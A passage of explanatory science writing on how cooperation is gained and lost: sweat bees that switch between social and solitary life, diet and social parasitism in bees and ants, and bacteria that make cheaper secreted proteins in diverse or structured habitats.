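Lineages can lose helpers as well as gain them, so a count of living species with helpers shows only the net result. Sweat bees are the best-known example. In 2002, Bryan Danforth concluded from their family tree that eusociality had arisen only three times in the group, rather than six or more as earlier estimates had suggested, and had been lost as many as 12 times.

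Season length helps to explain why some sweat bees are social in some places and solitary in others. A sweat bee queen typically raises a first brood of daughters, which then help her to raise the males and females that will breed the following year. Where summer is too short for two broods, daughters that became workers would have no second brood to raise. Jeremy Field and his colleagues tested this in 2010 by moving *Halictus rubicundus*, a species that shows both behaviours, between sites in Britain and Ireland. Some bees from solitary populations produced workers when they had a longer season. This species can therefore switch between helping and breeding alone without any genetic change.

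Diet may also be linked to where eusociality evolves. *Elevated rates of dietary generalization in eusocial lineages* compared how many plant families bees visit for pollen. About 59% of solitary species used no more than two families in a standard sample of ten pollen loads. Only five species from eusocial lineages did, and all five were sweat bees that had returned to solitary life. A colony that is active for months has to use whatever is in flower, while a solitary bee can time its short season to a single kind of plant. We can't tell from the comparison whether specialising caused these sweat bees to return to solitary life or resulted from it.

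Sweat bee workers can usually still mate and breed, so a lineage can abandon helping without losing much that it needs. In most ants and in honeybees, however, workers can't replace a queen and queens can't raise young alone. Such a lineage can hardly return to solitary life, but it can stop producing workers by exploiting those of another species. *Social parasitism and the molecular basis of phenotypic evolution* reports at least 12 origins of such parasites in bees and three in wasps, as well as many in ants. The parasites are usually close relatives of their hosts, and many have lost their own worker caste.

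### Cheaper secretions in crowded company

In bacteria, we can compare the energy spent on help directly, because we can identify from a genome which proteins a cell can release and which amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, they contain. Some amino acids take much more energy to make than others, and the cell can't recover them after releasing the protein. Released proteins are often public goods, which neighbouring cells can also use. If exploitation makes costly help hard to sustain, we would expect bacteria with more kinds of neighbour that could exploit them to release proteins that take less energy to make.

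In *Community diversity and habitat structure shape the repertoire of extracellular proteins*, Garcia-Garcera and Rocha (2020) searched 5,397 bacterial genomes and found 109,671 genes for released proteins. They used DNA surveys of water, soil, sediment, sewage sludge and animal or plant hosts to find out where each bacterium lives. On average, the amino acids in released proteins took less energy to make than those in proteins that stay inside the cell, and they took even less in bacteria from diverse communities. Diversity accounted for about 10% of the variation in the energy needed.

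Bacteria from more diverse communities tended to have fewer genes for released food-digesting enzymes, which neighbours can exploit, but more genes for toxins that harm competitors. Both correlations with diversity were weak (−0.16 for the enzymes and 0.18 for the toxins). Exploitation could explain the loss of enzyme genes, but so could a simpler process in which a cell loses the gene because its neighbours already release enough of the enzyme.

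Bacteria from more structured habitats also had more genes for released proteins. The theory of assortment predicts this, because cells that divide in soil or inside a host tend to stay near their relatives, while those in open water drift apart. In less structured habitats, the released proteins were of a kind that diffuses less far, so the producer probably recovers more of the benefit.

The relation between habitat structure and the energy needed to make released proteins is less clear. Garcia-Garcera and Rocha found no relation across all bacteria. Among the 136 species that lived in only one type of habitat, released proteins took more energy to make in structured habitats, as expected if producers there lose less to strangers. Soil bacteria were an exception, and their released proteins took the least energy of all. Their DNA has an unusual composition that favours low-energy amino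 acids in every protein, so this result is not by itself evidence of selection against exploitation. The study measured the energy needed to make each protein's amino acids but not how many copies a cell releases, so a protein that takes little energy per copy could still take a lot in total.

Plasmids are small pieces of DNA that can pass from one bacterium to another. Genes for released proteins were about three times as dense on plasmids as on the main chromosome. A plasmid that carries such a gene can turn a neighbouring free-rider into a producer. The benefit of helping then reaches a neighbour that carries the same gene for helping, even if the rest of its genome is unrelated.
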